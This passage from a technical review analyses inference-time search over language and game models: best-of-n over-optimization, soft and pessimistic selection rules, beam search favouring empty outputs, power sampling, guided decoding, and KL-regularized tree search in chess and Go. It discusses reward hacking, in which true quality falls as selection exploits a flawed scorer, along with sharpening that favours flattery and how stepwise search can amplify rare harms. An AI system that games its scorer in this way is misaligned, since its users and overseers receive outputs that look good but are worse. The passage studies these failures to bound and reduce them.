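where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and $p$ the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise the ceiling, and a less than ideal scorer may make things worse. For best-of-n, $K$ is close to ln n, so the useful number of draws grows in proportion to the amount of training data. The gain grows far more slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. If only 1% of responses are relevant,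 the ceiling starts lower and rises by about 84%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. The peak gold score rose with the square root of ln M, and this form accounted for 95–99% of the variation between proxies. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The outputs came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model whose training went beyond imitation.

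### When more draws stop helping

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that as n grows under best-of-n, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which pattern occurs depends on how true quality changes as one moves up the scorer's ranking of the outputs.

| Regime | Near the bottom of the ranking | Near the top of the ranking | True quality as n grows |
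|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | quality rises | quality rises | keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls | keeps falling |

Their theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. If $q(u)$ is the average quality of outputs that score above a fraction $u$ of the prior's outputs, the effect of increasing n is

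$$\frac{dR}{dn} = \int_0^1 q'(u)\,u^n\,(-\ln u)\,du.$$

As n grows, the weight in this integral moves towards the top of the ranking, so true quality under best-of-n can change direction as many times as $q$ does. Suppose the bottom half of the ranking is worthless, the next 40% is perfect, the next 9.9% is worthless, and the top 0.1% is perfect. Average quality is then 40 out of 100 with one draw, 61 with three, 5 with fifty and 63 with a thousand. The four regimes therefore cover every case only when $q$ changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a rise or fall in quality may not continue as n increases.

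Khalaf and colleagues generated responses with a model fine-tuned on example answers, without reinforcement learning. They used small Pythia reward models as proxies and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more pronounced when they trained the proxy on less data or reversed a quarter of the labels. Some proxies were so poor that true quality fell from the start, so not searching worked best. A few showed the late recovery that the researchers call grokking.

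The analysis by Huang and colleagues starts from the prior. Its central quantity is coverage, which measures how much a system would have to reweight the prior in order to produce good answers reliably:

$$C = \sum_y \text{good}(y)\,\frac{\text{good}(y)}{\text{prior}(y)},$$

where "good" is the distribution of some better model that one would like to match. If correct answers make up 1% of the prior's outputs and the better model gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions, then C is 100. A low C means good coverage. Writing ε² for the scorer's average squared error on ordinary outputs, they show that best-of-n falls short of the better model by at most roughly

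$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The C/n term shrinks as n grows, because good answers become more likely to turn up among the draws. The other term grows, because selection reaches further into the outputs that the scorer gets wrong. For some scorers the loss really is about that large, so the growth is not just a product of loose mathematics.

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is on the order of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. No method can guarantee better than about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$, which is smaller whenever the problem is solvable. With C = 100 and an average squared error of one in a million (on a scale from 0 to 1), the two figures are about 0.05 and 0.01. So best-of-n can fail to use some of the information in the scorer. When answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

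The imitator's quality therefore matters in a way that Gao and colleagues' experiment couldn't show. If the imitator often produces good answers, a few draws are enough to find one, and the scorer's mistakes on rare outputs are unlikely to affect the result. If the imitator is weak, the system needs more draws and so relies on the scorer's ratings of rare outputs, which are its least reliable.

### Judging by win rate

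Sriraman and Block think this verdict on best-of-n is too harsh. They question whether a numerical "true reward" exists in open-ended tasks such as dialogue, because people usually say only which of two answers they prefer. They measure success by win rate instead, and the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also show that the more elaborate selection rule that Huang and colleagues recommend can do arbitrarily worse on win rate.

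The two results are compatible because win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. A terrible output counts as one lost comparison. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare outputs that have a large effect on average reward but hardly affect the win rate.

Win rate seems reasonable to optimize in a writing assistant, but it is a poor measure of safety. In the earlier example, best-of-31 beats a random draw about 94% of the time, whether the overrated outputs are useless or disastrous. But if each overrated output has a value of −10,000, the system's average output is worth about −211, far worse than with no search.

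Even by win rate, too many draws make best-of-n worse. Sriraman and Block's remedy is the quantilizer described earlier, which picks at random from the top 1/M of the draws. They prove that its shortfall is at most on the order of

$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$ is the rate of misordered pairs, and $\mathcal{E}_M$ measures how much of the better model's behaviour would require making some outputs more than M times as likely as they are under the prior. Only the last term depends on n, and it shrinks as n grows, so extra draws can't cause over-optimization.

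In the example where one output in a thousand is overrated, with M = 31 and 10,000 draws, the rule picks at random from the top 323 outputs. About 10 of those are overrated, and the average true quality is about 95. Best-of-n with the same 10,000 draws scores almost 0. However, someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block did not test any of this on real models. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever people can tune n.

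### Gentler ways to select

**Soft best-of-n** draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ increases the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A system can therefore draw many candidates without always picking the highest-scoring one.

Khalaf and colleagues' **HedgeTune** chooses such settings using a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true ratings, perhaps from a more expensive model or from people. It looks for the setting at which slightly more selection would neither raise nor lower true quality. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which higher proxy scores no longer predict higher true quality among the outputs the method would return. HedgeTune can also set n for best-of-n, or the average number of draws for **Best-of-Poisson**, which draws a random number of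 candidates and returns the best.

To test these methods, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and corrupted only the highest scores, so that among the top summaries, better ones scored lower. Even when they corrupted just the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. With the trained proxies described above, soft best-of-n reached the same peak reward as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n grew. Best-of-Poisson also reached that peak, but its reward declines like that of ordinary best-of-n if the average number of draws is set too high.

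Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule discards outputs that score below a threshold and picks among the rest with probability proportional to how far they exceed it. An output twice as far above the threshold as another is twice as likely to be picked, whereas an exponential rule could make it thousands of times as likely. A separate constant, β, sets how strongly the rule favors high scores, so drawing more candidates doesn't make it favor them more.

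Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic rule with ordinary best-of-n at 8,192 draws, using Phi-3-Mini, a chat model with training beyond imitation. With OASST, the weakest scorer on these tasks, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6% relative to the model without search, while the pessimistic rule left it about unchanged (+0.9%). With a stronger scorer, LLAMA-RM, both methods raised accuracy by 12% on the school problems and by about 41–42% on harder ones. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and they had picked the best β for each comparison. The rule seems useful mainly as protection against a bad scorer.

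*Sample, Don't Search* proposes **QAlign**, a method that aims to sample from the exponentially tilted distribution described earlier. It starts with one complete output, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A version with a higher score usually replaces the old one, while a version with a lower score replaces it only some of the time, and less often the bigger the drop. After many rounds the outputs approach the tilted distribution, so extra computation makes the sampling more accurate without pushing the score ever higher. On maths problems QAlign did consistently better than best-of-n and majority voting. With a general-purpose reward model it also outperformed both across five benchmarks that included maths, instruction-following and truthfulness.

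QAlign is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors in the scorer. The exponential then gives nearly all the weight to the few most overrated outputs, so sampling the tilted distribution more accurately makes those outputs more likely to appear.

### What carries over from quality to values

Apart from QAlign's truthfulness benchmark, these experiments measured quality, either as the score of a gold reward model or as accuracy on tests. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model leaves out another source of error: people's ratings can differ from what they really want. For example, a rater may prefer an answer that merely looks right. A later section covers experiments on flattery and persuasion, which address this gap more directly.

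The mathematics carries over more easily, because "true quality" can stand for any trait measurable on a scale, including honesty. Different traits can then be in different regimes under the same scorer. Suppose higher-ranked answers are more useful but less candid. Usefulness then improves with every extra draw, while candour declines from the start. Tuning with HedgeTune on usefulness ratings would lead to more search, and those ratings would not show the decline in candour.

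Like ordinary testing, calibration also misses rare harms because they seldom appear in the sample. For harms no one has observed, a more useful figure is the maximum factor by which a selection rule can increase an output's probability with any scorer.

| Selection rule | Largest possible multiplication |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n or soft best-of-n | n |
| Best-of-Poisson | the average number of draws |
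| Random pick from the top 1/M | M |
| Pessimistic rule, with scores from 0 to R | about R/β |
| Tilted distribution (QAlign), with scores from 0 to R | up to $e^{R/\beta}$ |

The last two rows differ greatly when R/β = 10. The pessimistic rule can make a one-in-a-million harm about ten times as common, or one in 100,000. The tilted distribution could make the same harm up to 22,000 times as common, or about one output in 45, if the scorer gave it the top score and nearly everything else a score close to zero. A method can therefore have good average quality and still protect much less well against a rare disaster.

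## Steering text token by token and step by step

Best-of-n sampling chooses among complete outputs. A program can also choose among tokens, sentences or reasoning steps while the output is still unfinished. The simplest of these methods need no outside scorer, because they search for text that the model itself rates as highly probable.

### Searching for the most probable text

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, such as ten. At each step it extends all of them with every possible next token, computes each new sequence's probability, and keeps the ten most probable. It stops when the most probable sequence is complete. If it keeps only one sequence, it is the same as greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. Beam search was for a long time the standard way to get output from machine translation models, which are trained purely by imitation to predict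 the next token of a human translation.

Beam search can miss the most probable output because it may drop a partial sentence that would have continued well. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds the most probable output. Adding a token never raises a sequence's probability, so once the program has found one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable. It continues until there are no partial translations left to explore.

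Stahlberg and Byrne ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences from a news test set, with German as the target language. For 51.8% of them, the model's single most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3. Beam search did well because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Wider beams missed it less often and gave shorter and worse translations. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these models need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

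When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search still produced many that were far too short. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length fixed the lengths, but exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search.

### Why the most probable output is atypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which comes up about once in 38,000 runs. Each sequence with exactly ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable than that, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, so a run with ten tails comes up 13% of the time. The most probable sequence is therefore a poor guide to what the coin usually does.

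Text is similar, because a writer makes a less likely choice every few words, and an empty output avoids all of those choices. Suppose a translation model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to ending the sentence immediately, and 70% to each token of its best full translation. A 20-token translation then has a probability of about one in 1,250, which is higher than that of the empty output, but a 30-token translation has a probability of about one in 44,000, which is lower. This fits the finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

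Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that researchers had been blaming models for problems caused by searching for the most probable output. They drew 1,000 ordinary samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The samples resembled human translations fairly closely in length and word use, while beam search outputs were usually shorter and matched less well. The beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the German and English news sentences, and for only 5–8% of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences. The empty string was also rare, appearing about once in 1,000 samples when it appeared at all.

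A better model would not necessarily remove the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data that occasionally contain one of ten junk texts instead. If junk makes up more than about one example in 10²⁹, a perfectly trained model's most probable output is junk, even though ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. They also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model trained only to predict text, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. In two versions fine-tuned on full replies to users, the most probable response was empty for 16% and 7.7% of instructions.

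Atypical text can be better than typical text. Yoshida and colleagues also describe a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling error. By the same arithmetic as for the coin, a typical story has about ten errors, but the most probable one has none, which is what a reader would want. Searching for probable text removes scattered mistakes, which is why low temperatures made the chess networks stronger than the players they imitated. But it also favours any text short or repetitive enough to be individually probable.

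### Choosing the most representative sample

Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from speech recognition and translation. The program draws S samples and returns the one that is most similar, on average, to all of them:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{h \,\in\, \text{samples}} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h),$$

where $u$ is a measure of how well $h$ agrees with the sample $y^{(s)}$. An empty translation loses because it resembles none of the others. Majority voting on maths answers is the special case in which two solutions count as similar only if their final answers match.

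With 30 samples and METEOR (an automatic measure of translation quality) as $u$, the method averaged 28.8 on the test sets across six translation directions, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single random sample. Beam search still did better on German and English, by 37.1 to 34.4, but Eikema and Aziz thought more samples might close the gap.

This kind of search changes a model's dispositions about as little as search can. The program returns one of its S samples, so no output becomes more than S times as likely. It rarely picks an unusual output, whether harmful or brilliant. But if most of the samples share a fault, such as flattering the user, the one it returns probably does too.

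### Sampling from a sharpened prior

More recent work on large language models has returned to the idea that a model's more probable outputs are better, without going all the way to the single most probable one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each whole output to a power and sample from the result:

$$\text{sharpened}(y) \propto \text{prior}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

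Low-temperature sampling applies the same power to each token separately, which gives a different distribution from sharpening whole outputs. Suppose a model starts a solution with "Let" 44% of the time and always continues it the same way. Otherwise it starts with "We" and splits evenly between two continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling makes "Let" rarer (38%), because it compares only the first tokens. Sharpening whole outputs makes "Let" more common (55%), because its single continuation has a probability of 44%, while the two that start with "We" have 28% each. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole outputs suits reasoning, where a probable first step can lead to many continuations that are each improbable.

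Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution is impractical, as it is for the tilted one, so their program approximates it with the same cut-and-rewrite procedure as QAlign, using the model's own probabilities instead of an outside scorer. With α = 4, the procedure generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model not trained with reinforcement learning.

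| Method | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpened prior | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The frozen model came close to its retrained version on maths and beat it on programming, without a scorer or new data. But most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation.

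Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the gains come from sampling the sharpened distribution. They show that the existing programs don't reach that distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and mostly keep the most probable candidates. On Qwen2.5-7B, a newer program for sampling from the sharpened distribution solved 70.6% of the maths problems. A much simpler procedure solved 70.0%. It writes 16 solutions in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them.

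Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model to match the sharpened distribution closely, and it collapsed into overly short answers. This was the same kind of failure as the empty translation, seven years later and in a much more capable model. The approximate programs had avoided it only because they did not reach their target. A version of the model that already followed instructions did not collapse, and the same fine-tuning gave it the best scores in the study, including 78.4% on the maths problems, compared with 75.4% at low temperature.

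Searching over whole outputs by the model's own probabilities can strengthen a disposition the model seldom shows, even though no outside aim enters the system. Suppose the model that gives frank replies to poems 90% of the time and flattering ones 10% of the time has 1,000 equally likely frank replies, because honest criticism depends on the poem, but only ten equally likely flattering ones, because flattery is formulaic. Each flattering reply is then about 11 times as probable as each frank one, and sharpening with α = 4 makes about 99% of the replies flattering. The same arithmetic should favour any disposition expressed in stock phrases, including stock refusals. Real replies are not so neatly distributed, and none of these studies measured this effect, which accuracy on maths problems would not reveal.

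### Reweighting tokens by predicted score

With an outside scorer, a program can steer towards a high score before the output is complete. This is guided decoding. It needs a value function, which estimates from a partial output how well the finished output is likely to score. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the standard rule for choosing the next token $y_t$ after the tokens $y_{<t}$:

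$$\text{new}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \text{prior}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \times V(y_{\le t}).$$

Here $V(y_{\le t})$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the frozen model might finish the text, where $r$ is the final score. A larger $\beta$ makes the score affect the text less. If the scorer only accepts or rejects, $V$ can be the probability that the finished text is accepted.

For example, suppose a model begins 80% of its proofs by induction and 20% by contradiction, and that 10% of its induction proofs and 60% of its contradiction proofs pass the checker. Guided decoding gives induction a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and contradiction a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it begins by contradiction 60% of the time. This is also the share of the model's successful proofs that begin by contradiction. With an exact value function, the rule reproduces the tilted distribution from the discussion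 of reward training, one token at a time.

Steering at each step can save a lot of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a distribution can differ from the prior by a factor of only two at each step, yet by 2ᵀ over T steps. If T is 20, a program that samples whole outputs and rejects the unsuitable ones may need around a million drafts, while one with an exact value function needs only a few candidates at each step.

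In practice, nobody has the exact value function. Researchers usually train a network to predict a finished sample's score from its beginning, and the network's small errors add up over a long text. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the value function is exact except that it overrates one of two equally good tokens by a constant percentage. If that is 10%, the token appears 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. That difference would go unnoticed in a passage of 100 tokens. In 10,000 tokens, however, the token appears about 5,240 times, whereas chance alone would rarely move the count more than 100 away from 5,000. In another example, the value function is exact but always one token late, so it gives no guidance about the current token and the output is no different from the prior.

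To fix this, they let the program erase tokens as well as add them, with probabilities based on the value function. The program can then undo a bad choice even if the warning comes late. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, the result does not get worse as the text gets longer.

### Choosing among blocks and reasoning steps

Many systems choose among larger pieces of text, which reduces the compute needed for scoring. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep W partial outputs, sample K continuations of L tokens for each from the frozen model, and retain the best W of the resulting WK candidates. With one partial output and unlimited L, this is best-of-n. With L = 1 and every possible token as a continuation, it is token-level beam search. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also treats beam search and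 best-of-n as two settings of one method, which differ in how often they apply the scorer.

Zhou and colleagues built their scorer from two small models, one tuned on preferences and one not. It scores text by how much more probable it is under the tuned model than under the untuned one. On summarization, they used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters that had only predictive training. The search kept four partial outputs at a time and sampled four five-token continuations of each. The steered models clearly beat best-of-16 sampling with the same scorer. When the aim was just to make film reviews more positive, reweighting individual tokens worked slightly better than this search if the experimenters chose the strength of the reweighting well, presumably because changing a few words is enough.

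Small models can also steer chat models whose training went beyond imitation. Guided by 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models' own win rates were only about 10%. So a scorer doesn't have to be as capable as the model it steers. This is useful when the small model has good aims, but a small model with bad aims should be able to steer a larger one just as well.

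For maths and science problems, the natural block is a reasoning step, and the scorer is often a process reward model, a network trained to judge whether each step is correct. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual version, which generates K partial solutions, keeps the b best, generates K/b continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

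*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two scorers in such a search, a process reward model and perplexity, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. At width k, the program generated k continuations of each of k partial solutions and kept the k with the best scores. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under the model, so searching for low perplexity again favoured text the model was likely to produce. All three models had training beyond imitation.

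| Model | No search | Change at width 4, process reward model | Change at width 4, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.2% | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.7% | +3.4 points | about 0 |

The gains are more convincing than the losses. Dalal and colleagues ran each setting three times, and Llama's result with perplexity at width 4 had a standard error of 3.4 points, so its decline may be partly chance.

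They also derive a limit on how many candidates are worth comparing at each step:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where Δ is the gap in quality between correct and incorrect steps and σ is the size of the scorer's random errors. If the two are equal, the limit is about 3 candidates. If the gap is three times the error, it is about 91. The exponential makes a good case for improving the scorer before widening the search. But the formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the program draws. When correct candidates become more numerous as the pool grows, random errors of this kind shrink the gain from search without reversing it, as in the simple model of the winner's curse. If the declines are real, the likelier cause is that perplexity systematically overrates fluent but wrong steps.

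Trained verifiers have the same problem outside their training domain. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) increased the number of parallel solutions and the number of candidates per step together, from 1 to 8. Beam search remained competitive on a standard set of maths problems. On two benchmarks outside the verifier's training domain, it got worse as the budget grew, starting at a budget of about 5 on olympiad problems and about 3 on science questions. This is over-optimization at very small budgets, and one likely reason is that stepwise search selects among candidates repeatedly.

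### How selection compounds

Suppose a program writes a text in T steps and, at each step, draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Each step is then a small best-of-n choice, so given the text so far, it makes no continuation more than n times as likely. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

$$\text{new}(y) \le n \times n \times \cdots \times n \times \text{prior}(y) = n^T\,\text{prior}(y).$$

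KL divergence is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The divergences of the steps therefore add up, to at most

$$T\left(\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

The scorer evaluates 80 candidates whether a program chooses among 4 at each of 20 steps or chooses once among 80 complete drafts.

| | 4 candidates at each of 20 steps | One choice among 80 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model has to write | 4 drafts' worth | 80 drafts |
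| No output becomes more than | 1.1 trillion times as likely | 80 times as likely |
| KL divergence at most | 12.7 nats | 3.4 nats |

To reach a limit of 12.7 nats with complete drafts, a program would need to compare about 900,000 of them.

The extra distance also makes stepwise search effective. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a model in which every step contributes independently to the score, and finds that choosing among complete outputs takes exponentially more samples to match stepwise selection as the output gets longer. Suppose each of 20 steps is right half the time and the scorer recognises the right ones. Choosing among four candidates at each step gives 18.75 right steps on average, while the best of 80 complete drafts has about 15.3.

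Few outputs come near the trillionfold limit, because a text reaches it only if it has the top-scoring candidate at every step. How much protection a system loses therefore depends on whether a harm happens in one step or builds up over many.

Stepwise search can be safer than choosing among whole drafts when the harm consists of one bad step, such as a line of code that deletes a user's files. Suppose the prior produces such a step in one text in a million. Choosing among four candidates at each step makes it at most four times as common, provided that the earlier choices don't lead towards it. Choosing among 80 drafts could make it 80 times as common.

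A harm might need ten small moves in the same direction, each of which the prior makes a quarter of the time. The prior makes all ten in about one text in a million. If a program draws four candidates at each step, at least one of them is a bad move 68% of the time. If the scorer also rates the bad move slightly higher every time, the program makes all ten in about one text in 45. If it chose among 80 complete drafts instead, it would do so in at most one text in 13,000. No single step would look unusual to a reviewer, since the model often writes each of them without search. A conversation in which a system picks its most persuasive reply at every turn has the same structure.

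Guided decoding with an exact value function does not compound in this way. An exact $V$ for a partial text equals the average of $V$ over its possible next tokens, so the intermediate values cancel when the changes in probability at each step are multiplied together. The total change is then the same as for the tilted distribution, a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$ for scores from 0 to R, regardless of the number of steps. Errors in the value function don't cancel. If it can be off by 10% in either direction, each step can add a factor of up to about 1.1², which multiplies to about 45 over 20 steps and more than $10^{82}$ over 1,000.

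To judge how far selection by score has moved the output from the prior, one needs to know how often the system makes a choice as well as how many samples it chooses from. Best-of-80 has an 80-fold limit, but choosing between just two candidates at each of 20 steps raises the limit to about a million. To stay under 80, the program could make such a choice at only six of the 20 steps and would have to sample the other 14 without selection.

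## Tree search that stays close to human play

Tree search looks further ahead than the stepwise methods above. It tries several continuations and follows the promising ones for a few more steps before choosing the next step. Most research on tree search over imitative models uses board and card games. Games allow the clearest measurements because researchers can count both how often a program wins and how often it picks the move a person played in the same position.

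### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The standard method is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo used to beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. It combines a prior over the legal moves with a value function, which estimates the outcome of any position, from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Before each move, the program runs a set number of playouts, which gradually build a tree of possible futures. Each playout has three steps.

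1. Starting from the current position, the program chooses a move with the formula below, then the opponent's reply with the same formula, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree and evaluates it with the value function.
3. It goes back along the path and updates the visit count and average value of every move on it.

The formula picks the move $a$ with the highest

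$$Q(a) + c \times \text{prior}(a) \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found after move $a$ for the player making it, $n(a)$ is the number of playouts that have tried it, and $N$ is the total for all moves in that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that people are likely to play and that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of this second term. After the last playout, the program plays the move with the highest $n(a)$, or picks one at random with probability proportional to $n(a)$.

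The prior therefore determines which moves the search tries first. If the moves tried so far seem about equally good, the search first tries a move of probability p after about 1/p playouts, roughly the number of samples best-of-n needs to find an output of probability p. A search with 50 playouts will seldom try a move that people would choose less than 2% of the time.

### A penalty for leaving the prior

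AlphaGo's designers arrived at this formula by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what it optimizes. They showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the distribution π that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{prior}\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

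Tree search maximizes expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The exact solution is $\pi(a) = \lambda\,\text{prior}(a)/(\alpha - Q(a))$, where α is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose people play a quiet move 90% of the time and a sharp one 10% of the time, and the search values the sharp move 0.3 higher. With 50 playouts, the solution plays the sharp move about 12% of the time if c is 10, 33% if c is 2, and 79% if c is 0.5. More playouts also weaken the penalty. With c at 2, going from 50 to 10,000 playouts raises the sharp move's share from 33% to 94%. Keeping a longer search equally close to human play requires increasing c in proportion to the square root of the number of playouts.

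The KL divergence in this penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one used so far. It averages over the moves people would make, not the moves the search makes. It therefore heavily penalizes dropping a popular move, but does much less to stop the search from adopting one that people would almost never play. Suppose people would choose a move once in 10,000 times, it is better than the alternatives by 0.3, and λ is 0.05. The solution plays that move about 83% of the time, compared with about 4% under the usual direction of KL divergence, which gives the exponentially tilted distribution. So the penalty alone does little to prevent the search from choosing a very rare move with an outstanding score, though a short search will probably never try that move.

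### Chess and Go

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested whether this kind of search makes imitators less human. For chess they used three existing networks from the Maia project, each trained on roughly 10 million online games between players of similar strength. The networks covered rating bands starting at 1100, 1500 and 1900 Elo (beginners are near 500 and the strongest players near 3000). For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014, and tested it on games from the next two years. The value functions were learned from the same human games, so the search used no outside expertise.

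The search used 50 playouts per move. The table shows how often the system's first choice matched the human move and its score over 1,000 games against the same network without search, counting draws as half a win. The chess figures are for the 1900 network.

| Constant c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: wins against no search | Go: human moves predicted | Go: wins against no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
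| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

With c at 1 or more, search made the program both stronger and better at predicting people's moves than the imitation network alone. At c = 1, it scored over 90% against that network. It predicted people's moves worse than the network only at c = 0.5, the setting that kept search least close to the prior. The differences in prediction are small, but the standard errors are about 0.1 points or less.

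A one-point gain in prediction can go with winning 88% of games because a chess game has dozens of moves, and small improvements compound over them. The wins don't come only from removing random slips. When both sides sampled at a low temperature, which removes many such slips, search with c = 2 still scored 86% in chess.

Checking whether the system's top move matches the human's is a crude test, because several moves can be natural in the same position. Jacob and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, which is how surprising the human moves are, on average, under the system's full distribution over moves. For the 1900 network, cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 at c = 2. The variety in people's own choices doesn't depend on the system, so the divergence between people and the system fell by the same amount.

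An earlier study by the Maia team found that adding tree search clearly harmed the prediction of human moves. That study used a standard engine's settings, and Jacob and colleagues attribute their different result to the range of settings they tried. Strong play alone doesn't make a program human-like. Jacob and colleagues tested versions of KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, and these matched professionals' moves only 35–43% of the time.

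### Why search can make an imitator more human-like

A likely explanation is that strong players plan ahead, and a network that goes straight from a position to a move captures their first impressions better than their calculations. This is one reason for the ceiling on imitation described at the start. If the explanation is right, search should help most in predicting the moves of players who calculate a lot.

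At its best setting, search improved move prediction by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The best c was 5 for the first two groups and 2 for the 1900 group, so prediction of the stronger players' moves worked best with a weaker tie to the prior. For the 1900 group, search also helped more in slower games. It added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move, although the second figure is uncertain by about half a point.

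*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that searches more in positions where it expects a person to think for longer. Allie learned from 91 million online games to predict the next move, the time a person would spend on it, and the result of the game. Its search averages 50 playouts per move. The researchers tested four versions of Allie and a system built from Maia networks in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Three versions of Allie aimed to match their opponent's strength, and the fourth always played the move it predicted was most likely for a 2500-rated player.

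| Version of Allie | Average gap from opponents' strength | Strength shown against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no search | 127 Elo | 2136 |
| Likeliest move for a 2500-rated player, no search | 328 Elo | 2260 |
| 50 playouts for every move | 80 Elo | 2318 |
| Playouts matched to thinking time | 49 Elo | 2528 |

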